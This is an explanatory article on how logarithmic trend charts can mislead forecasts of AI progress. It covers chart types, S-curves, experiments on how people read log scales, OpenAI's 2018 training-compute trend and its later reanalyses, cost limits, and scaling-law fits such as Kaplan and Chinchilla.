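# How log-scale trend charts can mislead AI forecasts

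## What a straight line on a logarithmic chart means

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with a trend chart. A forecaster plots some measure of AI systems against the dates they appeared, finds that the points lie near a straight line, and extends the line to a future year or to a level that seems important. The measure may be compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Other charts use a test score or, like the one from the research organisation METR, the length of task that a system can complete. Some of these measures have grown too much to be legible on an ordinary axis, so many of the charts use a logarithmic one. Critics say that the axis, and other choices made before anyone draws the line, can lead forecasters to conclusions that the data do not support. Defenders answer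 that steady exponential growth is a real pattern and that a logarithmic axis is the right way to show it.

### Three kinds of chart

On an ordinary (linear) axis, the step from 0 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 200, because equal distances represent equal differences. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so the steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and from 100 to 1,000 are all the same length. Each of these steps is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, and five orders of magnitude are a factor of 100,000. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is about 316, because 316 is 3.16 times 100 and 1,000 is about 3.16 times 316.

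The most common type in forecasting is the log-y chart, with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear horizontal one, usually time. A straight line on it is exponential growth:

y = a·e^(rt)

A quantity that grows exponentially follows y = ae^(rt), where a is its value at time zero, r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln y = ln a + rt, a straight line with slope r. The quantity doubles when e^(rt) equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693/r. Most charts are labeled in powers of ten, so it is easier to measure the slope in orders of magnitude per year and divide 0.301 (the base-ten logarithm of 2) by it to get the doubling time. If a line climbs from 10 to 10,000 in six years, it rises half an order of magnitude a year, and the doubling time is 0.301/0.5, or about 0.6 years (seven months).

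Turn the axes round and the meaning changes. A log-x chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis and a linear vertical one, and a straight line on it has the formula

y = a + b·log x

With base-ten logarithms, every tenfold increase in x adds b to y. Suppose x is the cost of running a system, y is its score on a test, and b is 15 percentage points. Raising the score from 30% to 45% then multiplies the cost by ten, and raising it from 30% to 75% multiplies the cost by a thousand. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) proposed the name "log-x chart" because the technical terms, "log-linear" and "linear-log", are easy to confuse. The essay also warns that log-y and log-x charts mislead in opposite directions, because a straight line makes explosive growth look merely steady on a log-y chart but makes steeply rising costs look like healthy progress on a log-x chart. OpenAI's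 chart of accuracy against compute for its o1 model is a log-x chart.

With both axes logarithmic, the result is a log-log chart, and a straight line on it is a power law:

y = a·x^k

Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, and the slope of the line is the exponent k. If k is 2, doubling x quadruples y. If k is −0.1, as it might be for an error rate that falls slowly as a system grows, a tenfold increase in x removes only about a fifth of the error. Halving the error requires multiplying x by 2^10, or about a thousand.

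### One series on two axes

A hypothetical quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 in year ten. On a linear axis, growth over the first five years is nearly invisible because the points from 1 to 32 all sit in the bottom 3% of the chart. The curve seems to lie flat for years and then take off at about year seven, even though the growth rate never changes. The apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. If it stopped at year six, the take-off would seem to come in year three or four.

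On a log-y chart the same series is a straight line, which makes the constant growth rate easy to see but the size of each year's increase hard to see. The last year added 512 units, more than the previous nine years combined, yet the line rises by the same height as in the first year, which added one unit. The linear view is the relevant one for anyone who has to pay for the units or supply them with electricity.

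A log scale also makes errors look smaller. Vertical distance on a log-y chart represents a ratio, so a point that is wrong by a factor of two is off by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. On a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, that is 3% of the height, perhaps the width of the plotted dot. Small errors in slope also grow as the line is extended. By the time a line that is 10% too steep has climbed five orders of magnitude, it is too high by nearly half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three.

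Analysts nonetheless have good reasons to use logarithmic axes. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) explain in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* that the slope of a log-y chart measures relative change, so an exponential trend bends on it only when the growth rate changes. Their chart of Canadian COVID-19 cases makes it easy to see that the count grew tenfold in little more than a week in mid-March 2020. A logarithmic axis also keeps small early values visible. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) plotted the first weeks of the British epidemic beside the more advanced Italian one. The British curve looked harmless on a linear axis long enough for Italy, but on a logarithmic axis the two followed similar paths. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, on their teaching site Calling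 Bullshit, call logarithmic scales "too useful to dispense with", but they object to an axis that switches from linear to logarithmic partway along, as one did in a chart of income growth in the *World Inequality Report 2018*.

### Why an early S-curve passes for an exponential

Few things grow exponentially for ever. The usual alternative is the S-curve, or logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially, bends at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. It solves the equation

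y′ = r·(1 − y/K)·y

where y′ is the growth per unit of time and K is the ceiling. While y is tiny beside K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is that of an exponential with growth rate r. As y rises the bracket shrinks, and at the ceiling it reaches zero.

An S-curve begins by following an exponential, and on a logarithmic chart the two are hard to tell apart for some time after they diverge. The S-curve lies below that exponential by the fraction y/K, where y is the S-curve's current value and K is its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is therefore 10%, or less than 0.05 of an order of magnitude, which ordinary scatter in the data will hide. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the gap is still only a factor of two.

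Suppose the invented series had a ceiling of 10,240:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 931 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,551 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,802 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,141 | 2.01 |

Ten years of data can closely fit a straight line on a logarithmic chart, yet extending that line to year twenty can give a forecast that is a hundred times too high.

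Fitting an S-curve, or sigmoid, instead of an exponential rarely helps. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling. The paper constructs a family of curves that grow as pure exponentials up to half their ceiling. Below that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. Fits to noisy data also tend to err by placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues advise treating any estimate of the ceiling made before the inflection point as a lower bound.

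Oil production shows how hard it is to predict when growth will end. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak, but output kept rising. The S-curve argument is therefore a weaker objection to extrapolating a trend than it first appears. It gives good reason to think the line will probably bend, but little indication of when. Estimating the ceiling requires information from outside the series, such as the size of the population a disease could infect.

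### How people read the two scales

In 1917 the economist Irving Fisher claimed that the logarithmic scale never misleads a reader who is used to it. An experiment by Romano, Sotis and colleagues suggests otherwise. They quote Fisher in their summary of it on the London School of Economics' COVID-19 blog, and the full paper is *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020).

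Romano and colleagues recruited United States residents online and randomly assigned them to see the same data on American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020 with either a logarithmic axis (1,087 people) or a linear one (987 people). Asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so many people in the logarithmic group were probably not just guessing but misreading the flattening curve as a sign of fewer new deaths. The gap was wider on a similar question about an imaginary infection, which no one could answer from the news. For that question, the published regression coefficients imply about 92% correct answers with the linear axis and 10% with the logarithmic one.

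The participants then forecast total deaths a week ahead. The count was 39,014 at the time and went on to reach 54,256. The average forecast was 63,429 in the linear group (17% too high) and 71,250 in the logarithmic group (31% too high). More than half of each group gave a figure outside the 99% range of a standard statistical forecast. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

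A reader of the LSE post objected that all the questions concerned changes over about a week, the kind of question that suits a linear chart best, and that the logarithmic chart had no label between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues conceded that other questions or a better-labelled axis might have favoured the logarithmic group. The evidence for an effect on opinions is weaker still. Romano and colleagues found some differences in worry and in policy preferences, but an experiment by Sevi and colleagues with 2,500 Canadians found that the choice of scale made essentially no difference to support for confinement. That experiment did not test comprehension.

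In other experiments, people made better predictions with a logarithmic axis. Hutzler and colleagues briefed 122 volunteers on logarithmic scales, showed them twenty days of an invented epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day thirty. Forecasts from linear charts fell furthest short when the axis was long enough for a much larger outbreak. Forecasts from logarithmic charts were closer to the right figure, especially at the slower growth rates. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested 95 students in Vilnius on both reading values and predicting trends. When asked to read a value off the chart, 86% succeeded with the linear axis and 42% with the logarithmic one, where many took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500. When asked which of two countries' paths a third would follow, 96% chose correctly with the logarithmic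 axis and 60% with the linear one. Before any instruction, computer science students did no better than language students.

People seem, then, to be good at continuing a straight line but bad at turning it back into quantities, which is a problem for forecasting. In both experiments that favoured logarithmic axes, the researchers chose how the epidemic would continue, and neither experiment included a break in the trend. The American deaths were real data with slowing growth, and the logarithmic group overshot them by more.

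### The choices behind a trend line

Before choosing an axis, a chart's author has to choose what to plot. This is usually a proxy, because intelligence, unlike compute, is hard to count. The quantity's unit determines whether ratios mean anything. Bergstrom and West point out on Calling Bullshit that zero degrees Celsius is just the temperature at which water freezes. So 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and a "doubling time" for Celsius temperatures would be meaningless. Ratios of test scores can be meaningless for the same reason.

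The slope can also depend on which systems the chart includes, such as all systems or only record-breaking ones, and on the start date. Suppose a series doubles every two years for a decade and then every year for five years, going from 1 to 32 to 1,024. A line from the first point to the last doubles every eighteen months and, extended five more years, reaches about 10,300. A line through only the last five years reaches 32,768 by the same date. Both lines are straight, and nothing in the chart determines which one to use. The forecaster may also choose a curve instead of a line, either an S-curve or a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The lines and curves may all fit the existing data about equally well.

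A forecast that names a date needs a threshold, the value on the chart that is supposed to correspond to a milestone such as human-level ability. Because the trend is exponential, an error of a given factor in the threshold shifts the date by a fixed number of doubling times. Raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by about 3.3 doubling times, which is just under two years if the quantity doubles every seven months and almost seven years if it doubles every two years.

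## OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute: sample, end date and affordability

*AI and compute*, a May 2018 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, included a log-y chart of the compute used to train fifteen AI systems since 2012. The chart's line of best fit doubles every 3.4 months, and compute rose more than 300,000-fold over the period. If compute had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have risen sevenfold.

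### Fifteen systems

The 300,000-fold rise runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of September 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in October 2017. Amodei and Hernandez measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or nearly 10^20 FLOP. AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure of about 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. The increase is a little over 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so a line through these two systems alone is about as steep as the fitted line.

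For most systems, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the published design. For the rest, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by an assumed rate of use, usually a third. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error on a chart that spans eight orders of magnitude. The estimate for Google's translation system is less certain. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the published experiment but went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times more compute. They multiplied their estimate by about 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

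Amodei and Hernandez included systems that were "relatively well known", used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. They set no threshold for fame or compute. Their appendix lists important results that needed little compute, among them the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, about as much as an image network of 2014 and some 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero took four months later. Leaving such systems out makes sense on a chart of the largest training runs, but it means that the line doesn't describe the field as a whole.

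Amodei and Hernandez concluded from OpenAI's chart that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". They noted that new AI chips were on the way, and that the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They also wrote that cost and physics would eventually end the trend, and that past data could not show when.

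In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to the chart, going back to the perceptron of 1959. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. The older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but errors of that size are far too small to explain the difference between the two slopes. The addendum supports the claim that the trend changed around 2012. It adds no evidence about how long the faster growth would last, because every point after the change comes from the original chart.

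### More systems and a later end date

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, gathered estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems from 1952 to early 2022. They fitted lines to all the systems together, then separately to the "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of compute, and the remaining "regular-scale" ones. The large-scale group begins with AlphaGo in late 2015. The table shows the doubling times in months, with the number of systems in brackets.

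| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale (from late 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19) |

A sample with twice as many systems as OpenAI's still gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for the period up to December 2017, so the loose inclusion rule had little effect on the slope. Moving the end date four years later changed the doubling time much more, to 5.7 months. Starting the line in 2010 rather than 2012 makes almost no difference.

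The doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either half because the series drops in the middle. The fitted line for the first period ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. OpenAI's data stopped when the best-known systems were unusually large compared with those that came next.

AlphaGo Zero was one of these, as was AlphaGo Master, a slightly earlier version that Sevilla and colleagues include but OpenAI did not. Points near the end of a series affect the slope more than points in the middle. If fifteen points lie evenly over five years, raising the last two tenfold shortens a doubling time of 3.9 months to 3.4. An effect of that size is worth correcting, but it accounts for only part of the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months.

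When the series is extended past 2017, the same two AlphaGo systems flatten the later trend instead, because they come near its start. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, a 2024 update from the research organisation that continued this work, puts growth among the largest systems after 2018 at 4.2x a year without the two systems and 3.3x with them. It excludes them as untypical because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar effect among systems that set compute records between 2016 and 2022. Excluding the two shortened the doubling time from 8.5 months to 7.5. It also raised the number of record-setting systems from seven to nine, because other systems no longer had to beat the AlphaGo records.

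Sevilla and colleagues interpret their table in two ways. There may be one trend, in which compute doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Or OpenAI may have mixed two trends: a regular one that continued at much the same speed, and a large-scale one that split off when big companies began to spend far more on single projects. They prefer the second interpretation, partly because the single fast trend did not continue after 2017.

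The regular-scale column supports them, with doubling times of 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 after. But excluding the large-scale systems only shrinks the drop between the two periods from a factor of twenty to a factor of five. Sevilla and colleagues also picked out the large-scale systems by eye before choosing a statistical cut-off to match, and say they are not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI later replaced it with a simpler rule that counts a system as frontier if it ranked in the top ten for compute on release.

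### How long anyone could pay

Most of the growth on OpenAI's chart came from using more chips at once, so somebody had to buy them. Carey, writing two months after OpenAI, asked when the money would run out. Compute per run was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Subtracting the growth rates correctly gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, a slip that changes the dates below by half a year at most.)

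AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million, including trial runs. At the chart's pace of growth, a single run would cost $20 billion, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years. Within five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Special chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware. Carey thought this bold, since private money would run out first.

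Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, and they held, since the trend ended long before them. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020. Continuing the trend would have required costs to rise several hundredfold over that period. The trend therefore cannot have ended because the richest companies had reached their spending limits, which is what Carey meant by unaffordable.

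*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used American GDP as the upper limit on the cost of a training run. It started from the advertised price of Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran constantly at full speed. It assumed that this price would stay fixed, that anyone willing to pay could get the chips, and that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months. The largest training run would then cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than American GDP by June 2026.

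Relaxing the price assumption changed the date little. The cost would pass GDP in November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. Chips would run out sooner, because by December 2025 one run would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year. With growth this fast, the date depends almost entirely on the growth rate and little on most assumptions about the limit.

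The slope was the weak part of Lohn and Musser's trend line. They write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, but also that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times more compute than the network that popularised deep learning in 2012. For AlexNet and GPT-3, which are 92 months apart, that means a doubling every 4.8 months. On the day of GPT-3's release, their trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, while GPT-3 used about 3,600. The size of this shortfall also depends on the line's height. A line of the same slope through AlphaGo Zero would have stood at about a million petaflop/s-days by then, fifty times higher than theirs.

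They noticed that GPT-3 and its successors fell below the line, and correctly suggested that the slowdown might already have begun. On the trend line, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days, or close to 10^26 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, more than three years later than the line implied.

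But Lohn and Musser also concluded from the arithmetic that progress would need a "partial re-orientation" away from more compute, so governments should put talent ahead of computing power. Developers instead kept buying chips. Lohn and Musser had described a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, that would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and would be hard to spread across so many processors. The real GPT-4 came out fourteen months after their report and used, by Epoch AI's estimate, about half that much compute. Proving that compute cannot keep growing 11x a year, the rate implied by a 3.4-month doubling, does not rule out growth of 5x a year for a long time.

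### Faster growth as bad news

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, accepted OpenAI's figure but argued that it was a reason to expect less progress. Observers in 2018 already knew how far AI had come, so if compute had grown much faster than they had thought, each unit of compute had achieved less than they had thought. Faster growth in compute is also harder to sustain. So, unless something important changed, one should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and AI to have advanced less than hoped by then.

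Suppose someone had assumed that compute doubled every two years and then learned that it doubled every 3.4 months. The same progress would have taken about seven times as many doublings, so each doubling delivered about a seventh of what that person had believed. Garfinkel notes that people reason this way about other fields. Drug companies worry that research spending grows exponentially while the flow of new drugs does not, and nobody takes the rising spending as a sign that many new cures are near.

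The argument assumes that observers had judged the state of AI correctly. Someone who thinks observers had underrated it can revise that judgement upward without changing their estimate of the return on compute. Garfinkel also concedes that the optimistic reading would hold if human-level ability needs some fixed amount of compute that the trend would reach before it ended. (Carey's post compares the trend with several such thresholds based on the human brain.) Without such an argument, Garfinkel says, OpenAI's data should not make anyone much more confident that very capable systems are close.

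By Garfinkel's own logic, the reanalysis weakens this pessimism because it found that compute had grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, says that analyses built on OpenAI's figure were biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two. If 5.7 months is the right doubling time, each doubling delivered about a quarter of what the person in the example believed, instead of a seventh, and the growth was easier to sustain.

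Garfinkel was right that the fast growth would soon end, but there is less sign of the expected disappointment in AI progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Its *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Slower growth in compute did not bring slower progress, though this is not a clean test, because the newer models gain from methods that training compute does not capture and Garfinkel had made an exception for major changes.

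### The line extended to 2025

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 93 months after AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about 27 times over that period, growing 170 million-fold. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so extending the trend gives a training run of about 2.8 × 10^31 FLOP. At Lohn and Musser's price, that run would cost roughly $140 trillion, more than four times American GDP.

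Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run on its list, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so compute grew about 3,100-fold. The line is too high by a factor of 55,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude, which is more than half the height of OpenAI's original chart.

Estimates for recent models are uncertain because companies have stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI labels several of its figures speculative, and the top of its range for one 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is nine times the bottom. Larger runs may also have gone unreported. Such errors could change the size of the miss but could not remove it. Allowing for statistical uncertainty in the trend would not have helped much either. Sevilla and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months for the doubling time over the period that OpenAI covered, and even a doubling every 6.2 months gives 33,000-fold growth by July 2025,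 ten times too much.

The error depends on both the starting point and the slope. The table extends several trend lines from AlphaGo Zero and from GPT-3 (May 2020, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP).

| Start | Doubling time | Projection for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 months | 2.8 × 10^31 | 55,000 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5.7 months | 1.3 × 10^28 | 26 times too high |
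| AlphaGo Zero | 10.7 months | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7.5 times too low |
| GPT-3 | 3.4 months | 9.3 × 10^28 | 185 times too high |
| GPT-3 | 5.7 months | 5.6 × 10^26 | about right |
| GPT-3 | 24 months | 1.8 × 10^24 | 280 times too low |

The near-perfect fit in the fifth row depends partly on hindsight, because nobody in 2020 knew that GPT-3 was a better starting point than AlphaGo Zero. In a fairer test, Epoch AI estimated growth rates using only data from before GPT-3 and found 3.2x a year for notable systems in general and 6.9x for the largest ones. Extended from GPT-3 to July 2025, these rates give 1.2 × 10^26 and 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a wide range that includes Grok 4. With a larger sample, a forecaster in 2020 could have made a usable projection from a straight line.

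### How much growth slowed

The critics were right that the 3.4-month doubling time could not last, and the evidence for a slowdown around 2018 is fairly strong. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, a line with a bend near that year fits the largest systems clearly better than a straight line, with or without the AlphaGo systems. The date of the bend and the slopes on either side are less certain, because they depend on which outliers are included and whether the fit allows a sudden jump.

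Sevilla and colleagues list several possible explanations: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of running one training job across thousands of processors, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early deep-learning experiments were small for the hardware already available, so researchers could catch up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large, purpose-built clusters. This fits OpenAI's account of 2012 to 2017, which describes researchers moving from fewer than ten graphics chips to as many as a hundred, and then to methods that could use far more. If Epoch AI is right, the 3.4-month doubling time reflected a one-time catch-up with available hardware.

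Growth was still very fast after the slowdown. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The critics' argument about money still applies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending, and training costs are now rising 3.5x a year. At that rate, the 2,000-fold gap between AlphaGo Zero's cost and Carey's limit for private companies would close in about six years instead of four. Delays may also slow growth, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product.

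Some critics went further and thought that growth had nearly stopped. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and that compute was doubling more slowly than once every two years. This accurately described the record between 2017 and 2020, but the period was short and began with AlphaGo Zero, an outlier that was also the last point in OpenAI's series. The last row of the table extends a two-year doubling time from GPT-3. It misses Grok 4 by a larger factor than OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time does from the same start.

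## Scaling-law charts and the dispute over emergent abilities

Charts of training compute show what developers put into their models, while scaling-law charts relate that input to how good the models are. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. The best-known early set came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by an OpenAI team that included Amodei. The team trained language models with as few as 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They plotted error against compute, data and size on three log-log charts, and the points on each chart fell along a nearly straight line.

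### Half the loss for a million times the compute

The error on these charts is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and researchers average this over a large sample of text kept out of training. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−3), or about 1 in 20, and a loss of 6 means about 1 in 400.

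If a developer splits the compute budget in the best way between a larger model and more data, the fitted law is

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times the compute, which is about a million. The exponents for model size and data are 0.076 and 0.095, so if nothing else is in short supply, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the data.

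With exponents this small, a slight change in the fit changes the multiples a lot. Kaplan and colleagues also report a compute exponent of 0.057 for runs that all processed the same amount of text per training step, which gives a multiple of 190,000 instead of a million.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the million-fold figure to argue that the charts are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He objects that the lines are straight however steeply the returns diminish, and that automatic clipping and rescaling of the axes made each line run from one corner of its chart to the opposite one. A line with an exponent of 0.5 would look the same as one with an exponent of 0.05, so a reader must check the numbers on the axes to learn anything from the slope. The compute axis covers many orders of magnitude, while the loss axis covers about half of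 one. If an order of magnitude had the same length on both, the line would slope down at three degrees.

Ord then rewrites the formula in terms of accuracy, which he defines as 1 divided by the loss. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. In his view, better algorithms reduce the resources needed for each level of accuracy by some factor but do not change the exponents.

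Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that power laws mean diminishing returns, so they would not have disputed the basic point. A short note on Gwern Branwen's website, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, suggests that the term should now mean returns worse than the known power laws predict. This distinction helps forecasters because a law with poor returns can still be reliable. It doesn't answer Ord's complaint that the charts make poor returns look good.

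The 20th power depends partly on how quality is measured, though, and the data don't determine which measure is correct. The loss is already a logarithm, so the vertical axis of these charts shows the logarithm of a logarithm. In Ord's example, a fall in loss from 6 to 3 doubles accuracy as he defines it. Measured by the probability that the model typically gives to the right token, the same fall is a twentyfold improvement, from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

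A million-fold increase is also less absurd than it sounds, given the 600,000-fold rise from AlexNet to GPT-3. The Forethought essay cites estimates that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) was growing about 12x a year. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes five and a half years. Ord accepts that early believers in scaling, such as Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, had good reason to be impressed. They saw that a large company could still afford costs thousands of times higher, and that the result might be worth the money.

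*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues that progress along a scaling-law line continues only as long as efficiency keeps doubling or budgets keep growing. The line shows how much computation a given loss requires, but the time and energy needed for that computation depend on chips, number formats and software. The chart doesn't show whether efficiency or budgets are keeping up.

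### Why the line has to bend

A pure power law has no floor, so with enough compute the predicted loss would approach zero. Actual loss cannot fall that far because even an ideal model could not always predict whether a writer would choose "big" or "large". Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but said that one had to come, and they estimated roughly where from a contradiction in their own formulas. At large enough scale, their compute law predicts a lower loss than their data law allows for the amount of text such a run would use. The two lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The training run for Grok 4 used more than 500 times that much compute, and extending the compute law to that scale gives a loss of about 1.2.

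Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and its data become. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

Their main purpose was to find the best way to split compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer with a thousand times the compute would therefore make the model about 150 times larger and use six or seven times as much text. Other developers largely followed this advice. Several of the biggest models of 2020 to 2022 differed greatly in size, but each was trained on about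 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that both exponents should be about 0.5, so that a thousand times the compute calls for 32 times the parameters and 32 times the text. They trace the disagreement to two choices in the earlier experiments. Training normally makes smaller adjustments to the model over time, on a schedule that works best when it matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were worse than those of a shorter run with a matching schedule. This made training smaller models on less data look less effective than it was. Kaplan and colleagues also used mostly very small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, but the relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly at larger scales.

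DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters in 2021 had expected the best score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later, so a better use of the same compute put the field more than a year ahead of their forecast. The 2020 charts did not show that such a gain was available, because their lines, though straight over many orders of magnitude, described only models trained in one particular way.

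The new fit also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get the original data, so they recovered 240 points from a published chart by reading each dot's position and colour. Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods to find the best split, and the third, their formula with a floor, did not match these points. It implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, which was also roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs.

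One of the original paper's lead authors then confirmed the main cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. The published paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The advice to scale model and data together still held, but anyone who had extrapolated from the published formula would have been misled.

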